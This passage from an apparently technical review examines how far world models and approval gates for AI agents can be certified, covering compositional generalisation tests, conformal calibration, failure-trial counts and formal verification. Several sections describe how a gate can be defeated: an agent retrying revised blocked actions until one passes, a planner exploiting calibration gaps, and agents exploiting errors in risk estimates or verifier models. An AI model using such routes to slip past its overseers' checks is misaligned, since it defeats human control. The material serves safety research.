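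The comparison between tools is weaker evidence than a known split between training and test data would be, because the researchers assumed that the usual pairings were common in the training data. This is plausible, but they could not check it for every model. The tested models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, are also no longer the newest.

### Familiar states with unfamiliar actions

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of approving actions, because its training data are known and most of its models predict the effect of a given action. It trained world models on recordings of experts doing four simulated tasks, such as pushing a block to a target position, then tested them on eight new tasks in the same environments. In one of these, Avoid-T, the agent has to move around the block without touching it.

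For each new task, the researchers checked that the positions, angles and actions each fell within the training data separately. They also estimated how common the full combinations of state and action were in that data, and chose tasks with many rare combinations, though these were not always entirely new.

The study measured the ratio of a model's prediction error on the new task to its error on the original task, so 1 means no loss of accuracy. It also measured how often a planner using the model reached the goal. The study gives no chance level for either measure. To separate prediction from perception, the researchers also trained models that receive the true positions and angles instead of images. The table shows the results for one of these, a transformer, with errors measured over five environment steps.

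| Original task | New task | Contact with an object? | Error ratio | Planning success, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | TR-Route | No | 0.05 | 100% → 100% |
| Push-T | Avoid-T | No | 1.19 | 92.7% → 100% |
| Push-T | Stack-T | Yes | 476 | 92.7% → 70.7% |
| Push-T | Push-T Antigoal | Yes | 52 | 92.7% → 81.3% |
| Insert-Peg | Avoid-Peg | No | 1.45 | 74.0% → 92.0% |
| Insert-Peg | Extract-Peg | Yes | 54 | 74.0% → 16.7% |
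| Cube | Cube-Hop | No | 14 | 30.0% → 95.3% |
| Cube | Cube-Diagonal | Yes | 940 | 30.0% → 18.7% |

The models transferred far better on free-movement tasks than on contact tasks. Planning never got worse on the free-movement tasks, while every contact task had an error ratio above 50 and a lower success rate. The ratios can exaggerate the loss when the original error is tiny. The transformer's error on the original Push-T task was only 0.000005, so even a 476-fold increase brings it to about 0.002 in the model's own units. The fall in planning success from 92.7% to 70.7% is better evidence that the error mattered.

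A low ratio can also mislead, because a model that predicts familiar combinations poorly has little accuracy to lose on new ones. A generative model that also received the true state had a ratio of 0.58 on Cube-Diagonal, which would suggest excellent transfer, but its error on the original cube task was about 930 times the transformer's. A certificate should report accuracy on familiar and novel combinations separately, as well as the gap between them.

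Models that worked from images often had trouble even with free movement. On Avoid-T, DINO-WM's prediction error rose by only 14%, but its planning success fell from 74% to 11.3%. DriftWorld, which predicts pixels, had a lower error on Avoid-T than on the original task, yet its planning success fell from 43.3% to zero. The average error over all pixels can be low even when the prediction is wrong in the few pixels that matter to the decision.

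Nam and colleagues also identify a way in which a model can learn to ignore the proposed action. Suppose that an expert with policy $\pi$ produced the recordings and chose among a finite set of actions. In the recordings, the state $s'$ that follows a state $s$ then has the distribution

$$P_{\text{rec}}(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the true effect of an action $a$, and the sum averages it over the actions the expert tends to choose. Where the expert nearly always does the same thing, a model can fit the data by learning this average and ignoring the action it receives. To test for this, the researchers held the state fixed, substituted other actions, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less where the expert's behaviour was most predictable.

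This would be a serious fault in an approval system. Suppose warehouse staff always return chilled salmon to the cold zone within half an hour. A model trained on their log might predict that the salmon will stay fresh even when the agent proposes to leave it out overnight, so the supervisor would see a forecast of what the staff usually do.

The paper offers a conditional explanation for the difference between free movement and contact. Suppose that each part $k$ of the next state depends only on a few local inputs $u_k$ and on the current regime $r$, such as free motion, contact or grasping:

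$$z_{k,t+1} = T_{k,r}(u_{k,t})$$

A new combination of the whole state and action may then contain no new local input. If the model has learned each local mechanism correctly and can tell which regime applies, it can predict the new combination from familiar inputs. When the agent moves freely, its next position depends mostly on its current position and the action. When it touches another object, its next position can also depend on that object's position and angle, so familiar values are more likely to form an unfamiliar local input. Nam and colleagues present this as a sufficient condition, and do not claim that expert recordings are enough to learn the mechanisms.

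A model with a suitable structure might therefore handle contact as well. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes 3DGSim, a simulator that represents a scene explicitly in three dimensions. Though trained only on single objects hitting the ground, it generated realistic collisions between several objects. A fine-tuned Cosmos video model merged the objects into one mass before they touched. Local contact between two objects may resemble that between an object and the ground, which would fit the explanation in *AnyGoal*. The evidence is example scenes rather than an error rate, so it shows that such transfer is possible but not how often it works.

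### Models of streets and grid worlds

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a different kind of failure in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed an origin, a destination and turns such as "north" or "south-west", and the model had to predict the next turn. The model usually predicted valid turns, so it would look accurate in a test of single steps.

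The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the model's routes. They fixed the intersections at their true locations and added a false street only when real streets could not explain a route. The resulting map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they also reconstructed a map from correct routes into which they had introduced errors. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

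*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It finds an accurate map of the intersections and streets inside the model, and shows through interventions on this map that the model uses it to navigate. According to the paper, the fault may lie in the mechanisms that track the model's position and guide it through the map.

The dispute matters for anyone who hopes to certify a model by inspecting it. Neither finding a correct map inside the network nor measuring a high rate of valid next turns would be enough, because the model can still produce bad routes when many turns have to fit together.

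*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests knowledge of a world more directly. Its AutumnBench has 129 problems set in unfamiliar two-dimensional grid worlds, which an agent first explores without knowing the details of the later test. In one type of problem, the agent sees a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing content of the final frame from six options, so random guessing is right about 17% of the time. In another, one of the world's rules changes during the test. The agent gets full credit for reporting the change at the right moment, partial credit for reporting it late, and none for reporting it early. In the third, the agent must reach a goal.

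The rule-change problems are especially relevant to approvals, because a world model can become wrong without any new objects appearing. For example, if customs officers decided that sealed goods keep their clearance for an hour outside the bonded zone, the old predictions would no longer hold, even though every item and zone would still be familiar.

Agents have recently become much better at acting in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation tests this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. According to the foundation, the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard test setup. The same model scored 99.9% with context-management features designed by OpenAI.

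These scores measure how well an agent plays, not whether it correctly predicted the result of each move. An agent can do well by trying something, seeing that it failed and changing course, but this doesn't help if the first attempt deletes a database. In *AnyGoal*, planning success on Cube-Hop rose from 30% to 95.3% even though the transformer's prediction error rose fourteenfold.

### Storms stronger than any in training

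Weather models have provided an unusually clean experiment on missing training data, although they don't predict the effects of an agent's actions. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no samples with tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes, worldwide. Other versions lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

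Sun and colleagues report that all versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather. That measure therefore didn't reveal that storms were missing from the training data, but forecasts of those storms did. According to envfluids, the research group behind the study, the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, but it showed promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another.

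The regional test resembles a new combination because the training data includes strong storms and the North Atlantic, but no strong storms in the North Atlantic. The global test requires predicting an intensity that appears nowhere in the training data. Results were better on the regional test, which matches what Kang and colleagues found in their simulated physics. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines transfer between regions for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024.

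Newer weather models do well on real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 storms. The two operational models beat a leading conventional forecasting system by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models. Its developers trained it on a dedicated cyclone database, so its success supports filling gaps with relevant data. Neither study removed strong storms from training, so neither overturns the finding about extrapolation.

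### Tests of rules and tests of appearance

A correct prediction is evidence that a model follows a rule only if copying a similar-looking case would have given a different answer. The Flip Test meets this standard because its paired images look nearly identical but have opposite outcomes. The rule-change problems in AutumnBench also meet it. *TailOR* only partly meets it, because an impossible tool usually looks different from a usable one. The *AnyGoal* models that received the true state could not copy appearances, but they could still copy the expert's habits. A test that scores each video's realism separately can miss the error when a model generates the same convincing result for two scenes with opposite outcomes.

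In the physical experiments, models generally predicted new combinations best when the parts didn't affect each other. Predictions were correct for hanging objects swinging side by side, and predictions of free movement carried over to new tasks, but most models did poorly on impacts and contact. High accuracy on familiar cases can also hide failure on new ones, as it did for the networks that merged three lamps and the weather model trained without strong storms.

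There is much less evidence for software agents, because none of these experiments tests a world model of an office program or website on held-out combinations of accounts, files and permissions. Many rules in such systems are institutional, like customs clearance in the warehouse, and may not appear in a screenshot. Developers who want to certify such a model can't use an error rate measured on videos of falling boxes, so they will have to run the held-out test themselves.

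## What can calibration on past cases guarantee?

Split conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a world model's errors in past cases to bound its error in a new case. It works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution. However, the bound holds only on average, and only if the new case is like the past ones in a precise sense. Approval systems can break that condition in several ways.

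### From past errors to a bound

The method has four steps:

1. Fix the model. The developer finishes training and changes nothing afterwards.
2. Score the errors. The developer runs the model on a calibration set, which consists of cases with known outcomes that were not part of training. Each case gets a score, such as the absolute difference between prediction and outcome.
3. Take a quantile. With $N$ scores sorted from smallest to largest and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the bound $q$ is the score at rank $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
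4. Report a region. For each new case, the region contains every outcome within $q$ of the prediction.

Suppose the model for the invented warehouse predicts how many minutes a chilled item will spend outside the cold zone. The operator has 199 calibration moves and permits a miss rate of 5%. Then $k = 200 \times 0.95 = 190$, so the bound is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 12 minutes, a predicted time of 41 minutes gives a region from 29 to 53 minutes. Chilled goods spoil after an hour, so the gate can approve the move. A predicted time of 52 minutes gives a region from 40 to 64 minutes, so the gate should ask, even though the prediction is under the limit.

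The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. If it holds, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks among all the errors, so it falls within the lowest 190 with probability 190/200, or 95%. This is true even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model has a larger $q$ and wider regions. With fewer than 19 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5%, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the bound is infinite.

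### An average over cases

Written out, the guarantee for a new input $X_{N+1}$ with outcome $Y_{N+1}$ and region $C$ is

$$P\big(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The probability is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. Long-run coverage with any one set of 199 cases may be above or below that average, but it will usually lie between about 92% and 98%.

This property is marginal coverage. A supervisor who has to approve one particular move would prefer conditional coverage, in which the same inequality holds for each input $x$:

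$$P\big(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1}) \mid X_{N+1} = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 moves a year, 200 of them involve novel combinations, and the calibration set contains such moves in the same proportion. A miss rate of 5% allows 500 misses. The marginal guarantee would still hold if the regions missed the outcomes of all 200 novel moves and 300 of the others.

### Novel combinations

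The calibration set often comes from the same log as the training data and may contain no cases of a given combination. A new case with that combination is then not exchangeable with the calibration cases. For example, if peroxide and paint thinner never share a zone in the log, the calibrated bound is the same whether or not they react.

One repair is group-wise calibration, which computes a separate bound, with its own guarantee, for each group of cases. Every group then needs its own data. With a miss rate of 5%, the 600 combinations of item, zone and rule would need at least 19 cases each, or 11,400 in total, and each bound would be the largest of 19 errors. With 199 cases each, the total would be 119,400. The log has no cases of novel combinations. The operator could use broader groups, such as "moves that bring two chemicals together", but the guarantee would again hold only on average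 within each group.

Another repair is weighted calibration, for when the mix of cases has changed but each kind of case still behaves as before. Each calibration case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how common such inputs are in use, relative to the calibration data. If moves of chemicals rise from 1% of the total to 10%, their past errors count ten times as much. The cost is that somebody must estimate the weights, and that a few heavily weighted cases may determine the bound. For a combination that never occurs in the calibration data, the denominator is zero and no weight can help.

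### Calibrating on harmful actions

Calibrating harmful actions separately is particularly useful because a bound on their miss rate also bounds risk recall. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a real robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. The harm is spilling the rice. The robot uses a latent world model, which compresses each observation into a set of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. A classifier converts the prediction into a probability of a spill, and if that probability reaches a threshold, the robot stops pouring.

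The researchers recorded 50 spills and the probability the model had assigned to each beforehand. They then chose a threshold that should let through at most 12% of the movements that cause a spill. With camera images alone, the model had given more than half of the spills a probability below 20%, so the threshold had to be 2%. A second model, which also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper, had a threshold of 24%.

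In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14%, both with the camera-only model and with the model that also used touch. This is close to the target, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 27%. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only system allowed 18% of the pours and the system with touch allowed 60%. Calibration corrected the over-optimistic forecasts but could not provide the missing information about whether the bottle was full, and the camera-only system compensated by refusing most harmless pours.

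In a second experiment, a pan of wax sat on a hotplate, and the harm to avoid was heating the wax above 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the safety controller failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, the controller lifted the pan every time. A simple classifier using the ordinary images was 87% accurate at telling whether the wax was too hot, but accuracy was a poor guide because most moments were safe. The ordinary images removed only an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for infrared.

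Hidden conditions can also corrupt the calibration data. In a simulated version of the experiment, a vehicle crossed a hot area, and the ordinary camera showed burn damage only after the vehicle had left. The controller trained on those images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where it overheated but showed no damage. If developers had calibrated against visible damage, they would have counted this as a success. The outcomes in a calibration set therefore have to come from a measurement that reveals the harm, even if the deployed system can't make that measurement.

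### Errors that build up over a rollout

A bound on one-step errors doesn't directly cover a whole rollout, because errors carry forward and each step is another chance for the error to exceed the bound. If that chance is 5% per step, up to half of ten-step rollouts could contain at least one such error.

A simple repair is to divide the permitted miss rate $\delta$ for the whole rollout by the number of steps $T$. The chance of any miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so

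$$P(\text{any miss}) \le T \cdot \frac{\delta}{T} = \delta$$

Splitting the total miss rate evenly across steps means each step's bound must hold more often. For ten steps and a total miss rate of 5%, each step may miss only 0.5% of the time. With 199 calibration cases, the required rank is then 199, so the bound is the largest error in the set. With 11 steps, the required rank is 200, which exceeds the number of cases, so the bound is infinite.

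*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) used this division in a planner that works from camera images. The planner calculates how one-step errors of the calibrated size could spread through a plan. This gives a tube, the set of states the robot might reach at each step. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube avoids the states that a separate learned checker marks as forbidden.

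They tested the planner in simulation on three tasks, with 35 combinations of start and goal for each:

| Task | Constraint | Permitted miss rate | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | Keep one joint out of a range of angles | 10% | 35 of 35 |
| Moving a cube | Keep the gripper below 9 cm | 10% | 33 of 35 |
| Moving a rope with two arms | Clear an obstacle | 40% | 35 of 35 |

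The margins for error clearly mattered in two of the tasks. Without them, the same planner stayed safe in only 25–31% of the cube runs and 69–78% of the rope runs. On the two-joint arm it was also safe every time, so that task is little evidence of the value of calibration. The guarantee permitted a miss rate of 40%, so the rope result was much better than required.

The theorem assumes that errors during each run are exchangeable with the calibration errors. It also assumes that the planner's error sets are large enough to contain the calibrated ones at the states the robot reaches, and that the controller handles all such errors correctly in a linear approximation of the learned model. The theorem covers only whether the robot stays in the tube, and does not cover the learned checker's miss rate.

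Nath and colleagues describe the calibration data as held out in the main text, but report in the appendix that the data came from the same expert runs they used to train the models. If the model had already fitted those cases, its errors on them would understate its errors on new cases. Expert runs may also differ from those of a planner that avoids obstacles, although the planner limits this difference by keeping its tubes within a region that covers 90% of the calibration states. Nath and colleagues also ran a rope task on real robot arms, but only with the basic planner, which has no safety margins.

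Another repair is to give each whole trajectory a single score. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, did this for simulated parking from overhead images. They divided the error in each coordinate at each step by a typical scale for that coordinate and step, then took the largest value in the trajectory:

$$R = \max_{h,\,d} \frac{|\text{error}_{h,d}|}{\sigma_{h,d}}$$

Here $h$ is the step, $d$ is the coordinate and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the scale. A bound on $R$ covers all steps at once, regardless of how the errors at different steps are related. But each trajectory yields only one score, and the bound applies only up to the horizon used in calibration. The paper used 1,000 calibration trajectories of about 5 or 6 seconds and a miss rate of 5%, so the bound was the 951st smallest score.

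The system also prepares a backup manoeuvre that stops the vehicle, and it keeps as much of a proposed plan as it can while a safe stop remains available. Across 288 trials with a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic car park, no vehicle collided, left the workspace or jackknifed. Parking succeeded in 84.4% of runs with the car, 82.3% with the tractor and trailer, and 99.0% in the photorealistic car park. With the whole safety check switched off, 34.4% of the trailer runs were unsafe. Removing only the calibrated margins also led to some unsafe runs in the two simpler settings.

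The formal guarantee covers only a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, whereas in these tests the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds. It applies only at the ends of those intervals, and it requires a valid backup manoeuvre at the start. It also assumes that the system's map of obstacles is conservative, because the calibration covers only errors in predicted motion.

### An agent that changes what it meets

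Calibration data describe how the environment responded to the agent's past behaviour. If the agent acts differently, the environment may respond differently too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car passing a pedestrian. The car keeps a distance from the pedestrian's predicted path, based on past prediction errors. If those errors are small, the car can plan a closer pass. But the pedestrian may react to the closer car, so the old errors may no longer apply.

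Their repair is to work in rounds. After each round, they measure the error bound $q_j$ under the current plan $\pi_j$, then add an allowance for the next change of plan:

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

The new safety radius is $r_{j+1}$. The last factor is the largest change in the car's controls at any moment, and $\beta$ is the most that the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of that change. Since the new plan also depends on the new radius, the method must find a radius that satisfies both conditions.

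In a simulation with a 90% coverage target, this method kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank. When the method was recalibrated each round without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered. Calibrating only once also led to coverage near zero. The effect depends on how strongly others react. In a second study, with drones trained to avoid one another, there were no collisions with any method.

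The repair needs a starting radius known to be safe, fresh data in every round (1,000 runs in the pedestrian study), and a reliable value of $\beta$. A reliable $\beta$ is hard to get for software agents. Changing one character in a file path can change which file a command deletes, so there may be no useful limit on how much a small change in the action changes the outcome. Adaptive methods avoid $\beta$ by widening the regions after a miss, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the guarantees of such methods hold only on average over time. In an approval system, the harm may already have happened by the time the regions are widened.

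### A planner that searches for good predictions

Even if the environment never changes, choosing an action by its prediction can invalidate the bound. Suppose a planner compares 100 routes through the warehouse. Each route costs €1,000, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of €100. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about €750 on average. Adding €164 to a prediction gives an upper bound that holds for 95% of routes picked at random. The bound fails for the route that looks cheapest in more than 99% of searches, because it fails whenever any of the 100 predictions is more than €164 too low.

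This effect is called the optimiser's curse. It is weaker when the candidates differ more in true quality or when their errors are similar, but a stronger search makes it worse. A gate can cause it even without a planner. If an agent may revise a blocked action and each harmful revision has an independent 10% chance of passing, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one passes.

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage does not hold simultaneously for all the candidates the planner examines. They therefore have to assume that the selected plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, which followed recorded actions rather than actions chosen by a search. Their planner samples 960 to 3,840 candidates per planning cycle, though it averages them instead of taking the best.

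A stronger guarantee requires a bound that holds for all candidates at once. For a list fixed in advance, developers can divide the miss rate by the number of candidates, as with the steps of a rollout. Dividing 5% among 3,840 candidates would take at least 76,799 calibration trajectories, and with that many, the bound would be the largest error in the set. Developers could instead run every candidate from each calibration situation and record the worst error. This gives a tighter bound when the candidates' errors are similar, but it requires a trusted simulator or an environment they can reset.

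Developers could also calibrate only on the plans that the planner selects. The scores would then include the effect of the search, but someone would have to carry out those plans, including the harmful ones. Changing the margin would also change which plans the planner selects, which is the same problem as in the example of the car and the pedestrian.

### How many failure-free trials are enough?

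Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing the complete system, including the planner and the gate, and counting failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, this probability must be at most 5% when $p = 0.001$:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

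Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below about $3/n$. If the developers plan in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4,740 trials. If they change the model after a failure, they have to start counting again.

By this calculation, the 288 parking runs without a failure show a failure rate below about 1.0%, and the 35 rope runs without a failure show a rate below about 8.2%. These figures apply only to the simulated test conditions, and only if the test scenarios were a random sample of those conditions.

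The developers also have to decide what counts as a trial. If 2% of proposed moves are harmful, 2,995 moves include only about 60 harmful ones. Catching all 60 would show that risk recall is above about 95%. Showing that it is above 99.9% would take 2,995 harmful moves, or about 150,000 proposed moves.

Certifying each of the 600 combinations separately takes 600 × 2,995 clean trials, or about 1.8 million. Even then, each certificate has a 5% chance of error. If every combination failed 0.1% of the time, about 30 of the 600 would still pass. To have 95% confidence in all 600 certificates together, the developers would need 9,388 clean trials per combination, or about 5.6 million in total.

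Pooling the combinations bounds only their average failure rate. If 2,995 trials in total, about five for each combination, all succeed, this shows that the average is below 0.1%. With equal numbers of trials, one combination could still fail 60% of the time if the others never failed, because 60% divided by 600 is 0.1%. If the trials follow the mix of ordinary use, a combination that makes up one move in 10,000 could fail every time and add only 0.01 percentage points to the average.

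Using the pooled result to certify each combination assumes that all combinations have about the same failure rate. The compositional gap is a reason to doubt this for novel combinations. Five clean trials per combination are too few to show that the rates are similar, so the assumption needs other support, such as from chemistry.

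## What can formal verification add?

Testing the warehouse's 600 combinations separately takes millions of trials, but a proof can cover all of them at once. If someone writes the handling rules as a program or a set of equations, a proof can show that no permitted move closes a zone. The proof is about the written rules, so its value depends on how well they match the real warehouse.

### A proof relative to a model

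Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems around such proofs. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model gives a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

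The verifier acts as a gate, and the AI that proposes the actions can remain a black box. An untrusted AI can also search for the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, humans can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code.

Suppose the warehouse operator's model has rules for spoilage, crushing, dispatch and customs, but no rule for an oxidiser and a solvent in the same zone. The specification is that no zone may close. The agent proposes to move peroxide next to the paint thinner in zone 4, and the verifier finds this proof:

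1. Zone 4 is open before the move.
2. No rule in the model closes a zone.
3. Therefore, zone 4 is open after the move.

The proof is valid, so the gate approves the move. The fire alarm then goes off and the zone closes. If the model had included the missing rule, step 2 would have been false and there would have been no proof. The verifier would have blocked every pairing of an oxidiser and a solvent, including pairs nobody had tested.

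Let $F_M(s,a)$ be the set of outcomes that the model allows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $F_W(s,a)$ the set of outcomes that can really occur. The proof shows that every outcome in $F_M$ is safe. The action is therefore safe in the real world if

$$F_W(s,a) \subseteq F_M(s,a)$$

The model can be vague, as long as it doesn't leave out anything that can happen. For example, it could allow zone 4 either to stay open or to close. No proof would then exist, and the system could return "ask". Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much where feasible. The proof assumes that the model meets this requirement but cannot establish that it does.

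Real systems have failed in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
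| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models written by people |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

On this scale, the video models that predict falling boxes are at Level 1. The warehouse model could reach Level 3 if a chemist and a customs specialist audited it. Level 4 would make little sense for the customs rule, because no law of physics determines when goods lose their clearance. But one system can mix levels, so the operator could model the sensors more rigorously than the customs rule.

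A separate scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A certificate should grade both the verifier and the world model, because a Level 9 verifier can prove something about a Level 1 model that nobody has audited.

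They also account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. If that chance is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this gives 90.5% for 100 steps and 36.8% for 1,000. $\epsilon$ has to come from outside the proof, for example statistical tests. An $\epsilon$ averaged over all moves would be too low for the peroxide move, where the model is certain to be wrong.

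### Keeping several hypotheses

When the logged data are not enough to determine which model is right, a system can keep several and refuse an action if any plausible one predicts harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. The true risk is then no higher than the highest risk any member predicts, even if nobody knows which member is right.

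In practice some theories are more plausible than others. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, which the data update to a posterior probability. The system ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps the $n$th one if

$$P(i_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is the data and $\alpha$ sets how plausible a hypothesis must be to stay on the list. The system refuses an action if any hypothesis on the list gives a probability of harm above a limit $C$.

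The warehouse log, for instance, fits world A, where peroxide and paint thinner do not react, and world B, where they set off the alarm, equally well. Suppose a chemist gives world A a probability of 90% and world B 10%. The average probability of harm is then 10%, so a gate that limits this average to 20% approves the move. With $\alpha = 0.004$, world B stays on the list because $0.1 \ge 0.004$. Harm is certain in world B, so the cautious gate rejects the move.

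Bengio and colleagues prove that the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest prediction on the list, for every action and at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The condition is

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$$

where $P(i^*)$ is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The proof first shows that the expected value of $1/P(i^* \mid D)$ never increases as data arrive. The chance that misleading data will ever push the posterior of the truth below $\delta P(i^*)$ is therefore at most $\delta$. Otherwise its posterior stays above $\alpha$. The sum in the ranking rule is at most 1, so the true hypothesis stays on the list.

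The result requires above all that the true hypothesis is among those considered. Suppose the two chemicals give off a gas that spoils nearby food, but nobody included this possibility. Then $P(i^*) = 0$, and no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Even if the true hypothesis is included, its prior is unknown, so someone must choose $\alpha$ without knowing whether it is small enough. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005 if the true hypothesis has a prior of 10%, but below 0.00005 if the prior is 0.1%.

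Another result in the paper avoids the choice of $\alpha$ by assuming that the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution. It holds once the dataset is large enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how large. It also requires the hypotheses to give different distributions for the data. Nothing in the log distinguishes world A from world B, so this result cannot help with the peroxide.

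Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten possible actions, each with an unknown average reward. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. The system considered 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, including the true one, so 95% confidence would have required $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was near zero, the gate refused almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were low. When $\alpha$ was near one, the gate rarely refused and explosions were frequent. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the system usually underestimated the danger when $\alpha$ was high.

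A limit on the risk of each action doesn't bound the risk of a long task. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk of an explosion have a 93% chance of causing at least one. When the limit on harm was 10% per action, even a gate given the true hypothesis allowed many deaths.

The paper lists excess caution as an open problem. For example, if wine and salmon never appear together in the log, the log is consistent with the hypothesis that they react. Unless that hypothesis has a very low prior, the gate will block any action that combines them, so the log will never contain the evidence to rule it out. Other open problems are how to compute the posterior for realistic models and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Exploitation is also a concern with proofs, because a plan may pass the verifier only by relying on a gap in the model.

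### World models written as programs

A world model is easier to audit and to prove things about if people can read it. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes its world model as a Python program to explain what it has observed. In tests on grid worlds and planning tasks, the agent could transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing the code.

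WorldCoder models the whole environment with a single program, which becomes hard to find as the environment grows more complex. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) instead learns hundreds of small programs called experts. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one expert might encode the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform sets the player's horizontal velocity to −2.

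To learn the experts, a language model reads short pieces of recorded play and writes candidate programs. An optimiser then gives each program a weight $\theta_i$ so that their combined predictions fit the recordings, and the system deletes programs with low weights. It repeats the process when new data arrive. The combined prediction for the next observation $o_{t+1}$ is

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

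An expert that makes no prediction about part of the scene gives every value of that part the same probability, so it has no effect on the product. In principle, a part about which no expert makes a prediction could be a signal to return "ask". But a broad rule such as "zones stay open" would hide that signal in the peroxide case.

A reviewer can read each rule and its weight. For example, a program fitted to the warehouse log might contain a rule that closes zone 2 when two particular chemicals meet there, and a chemist could see that the rule should apply to every oxidiser and solvent, in every zone. A missing rule is harder to notice, and a long program can make it harder still. The PoE-World model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100, but it wrongly let the player fly around the map and fire bullets.

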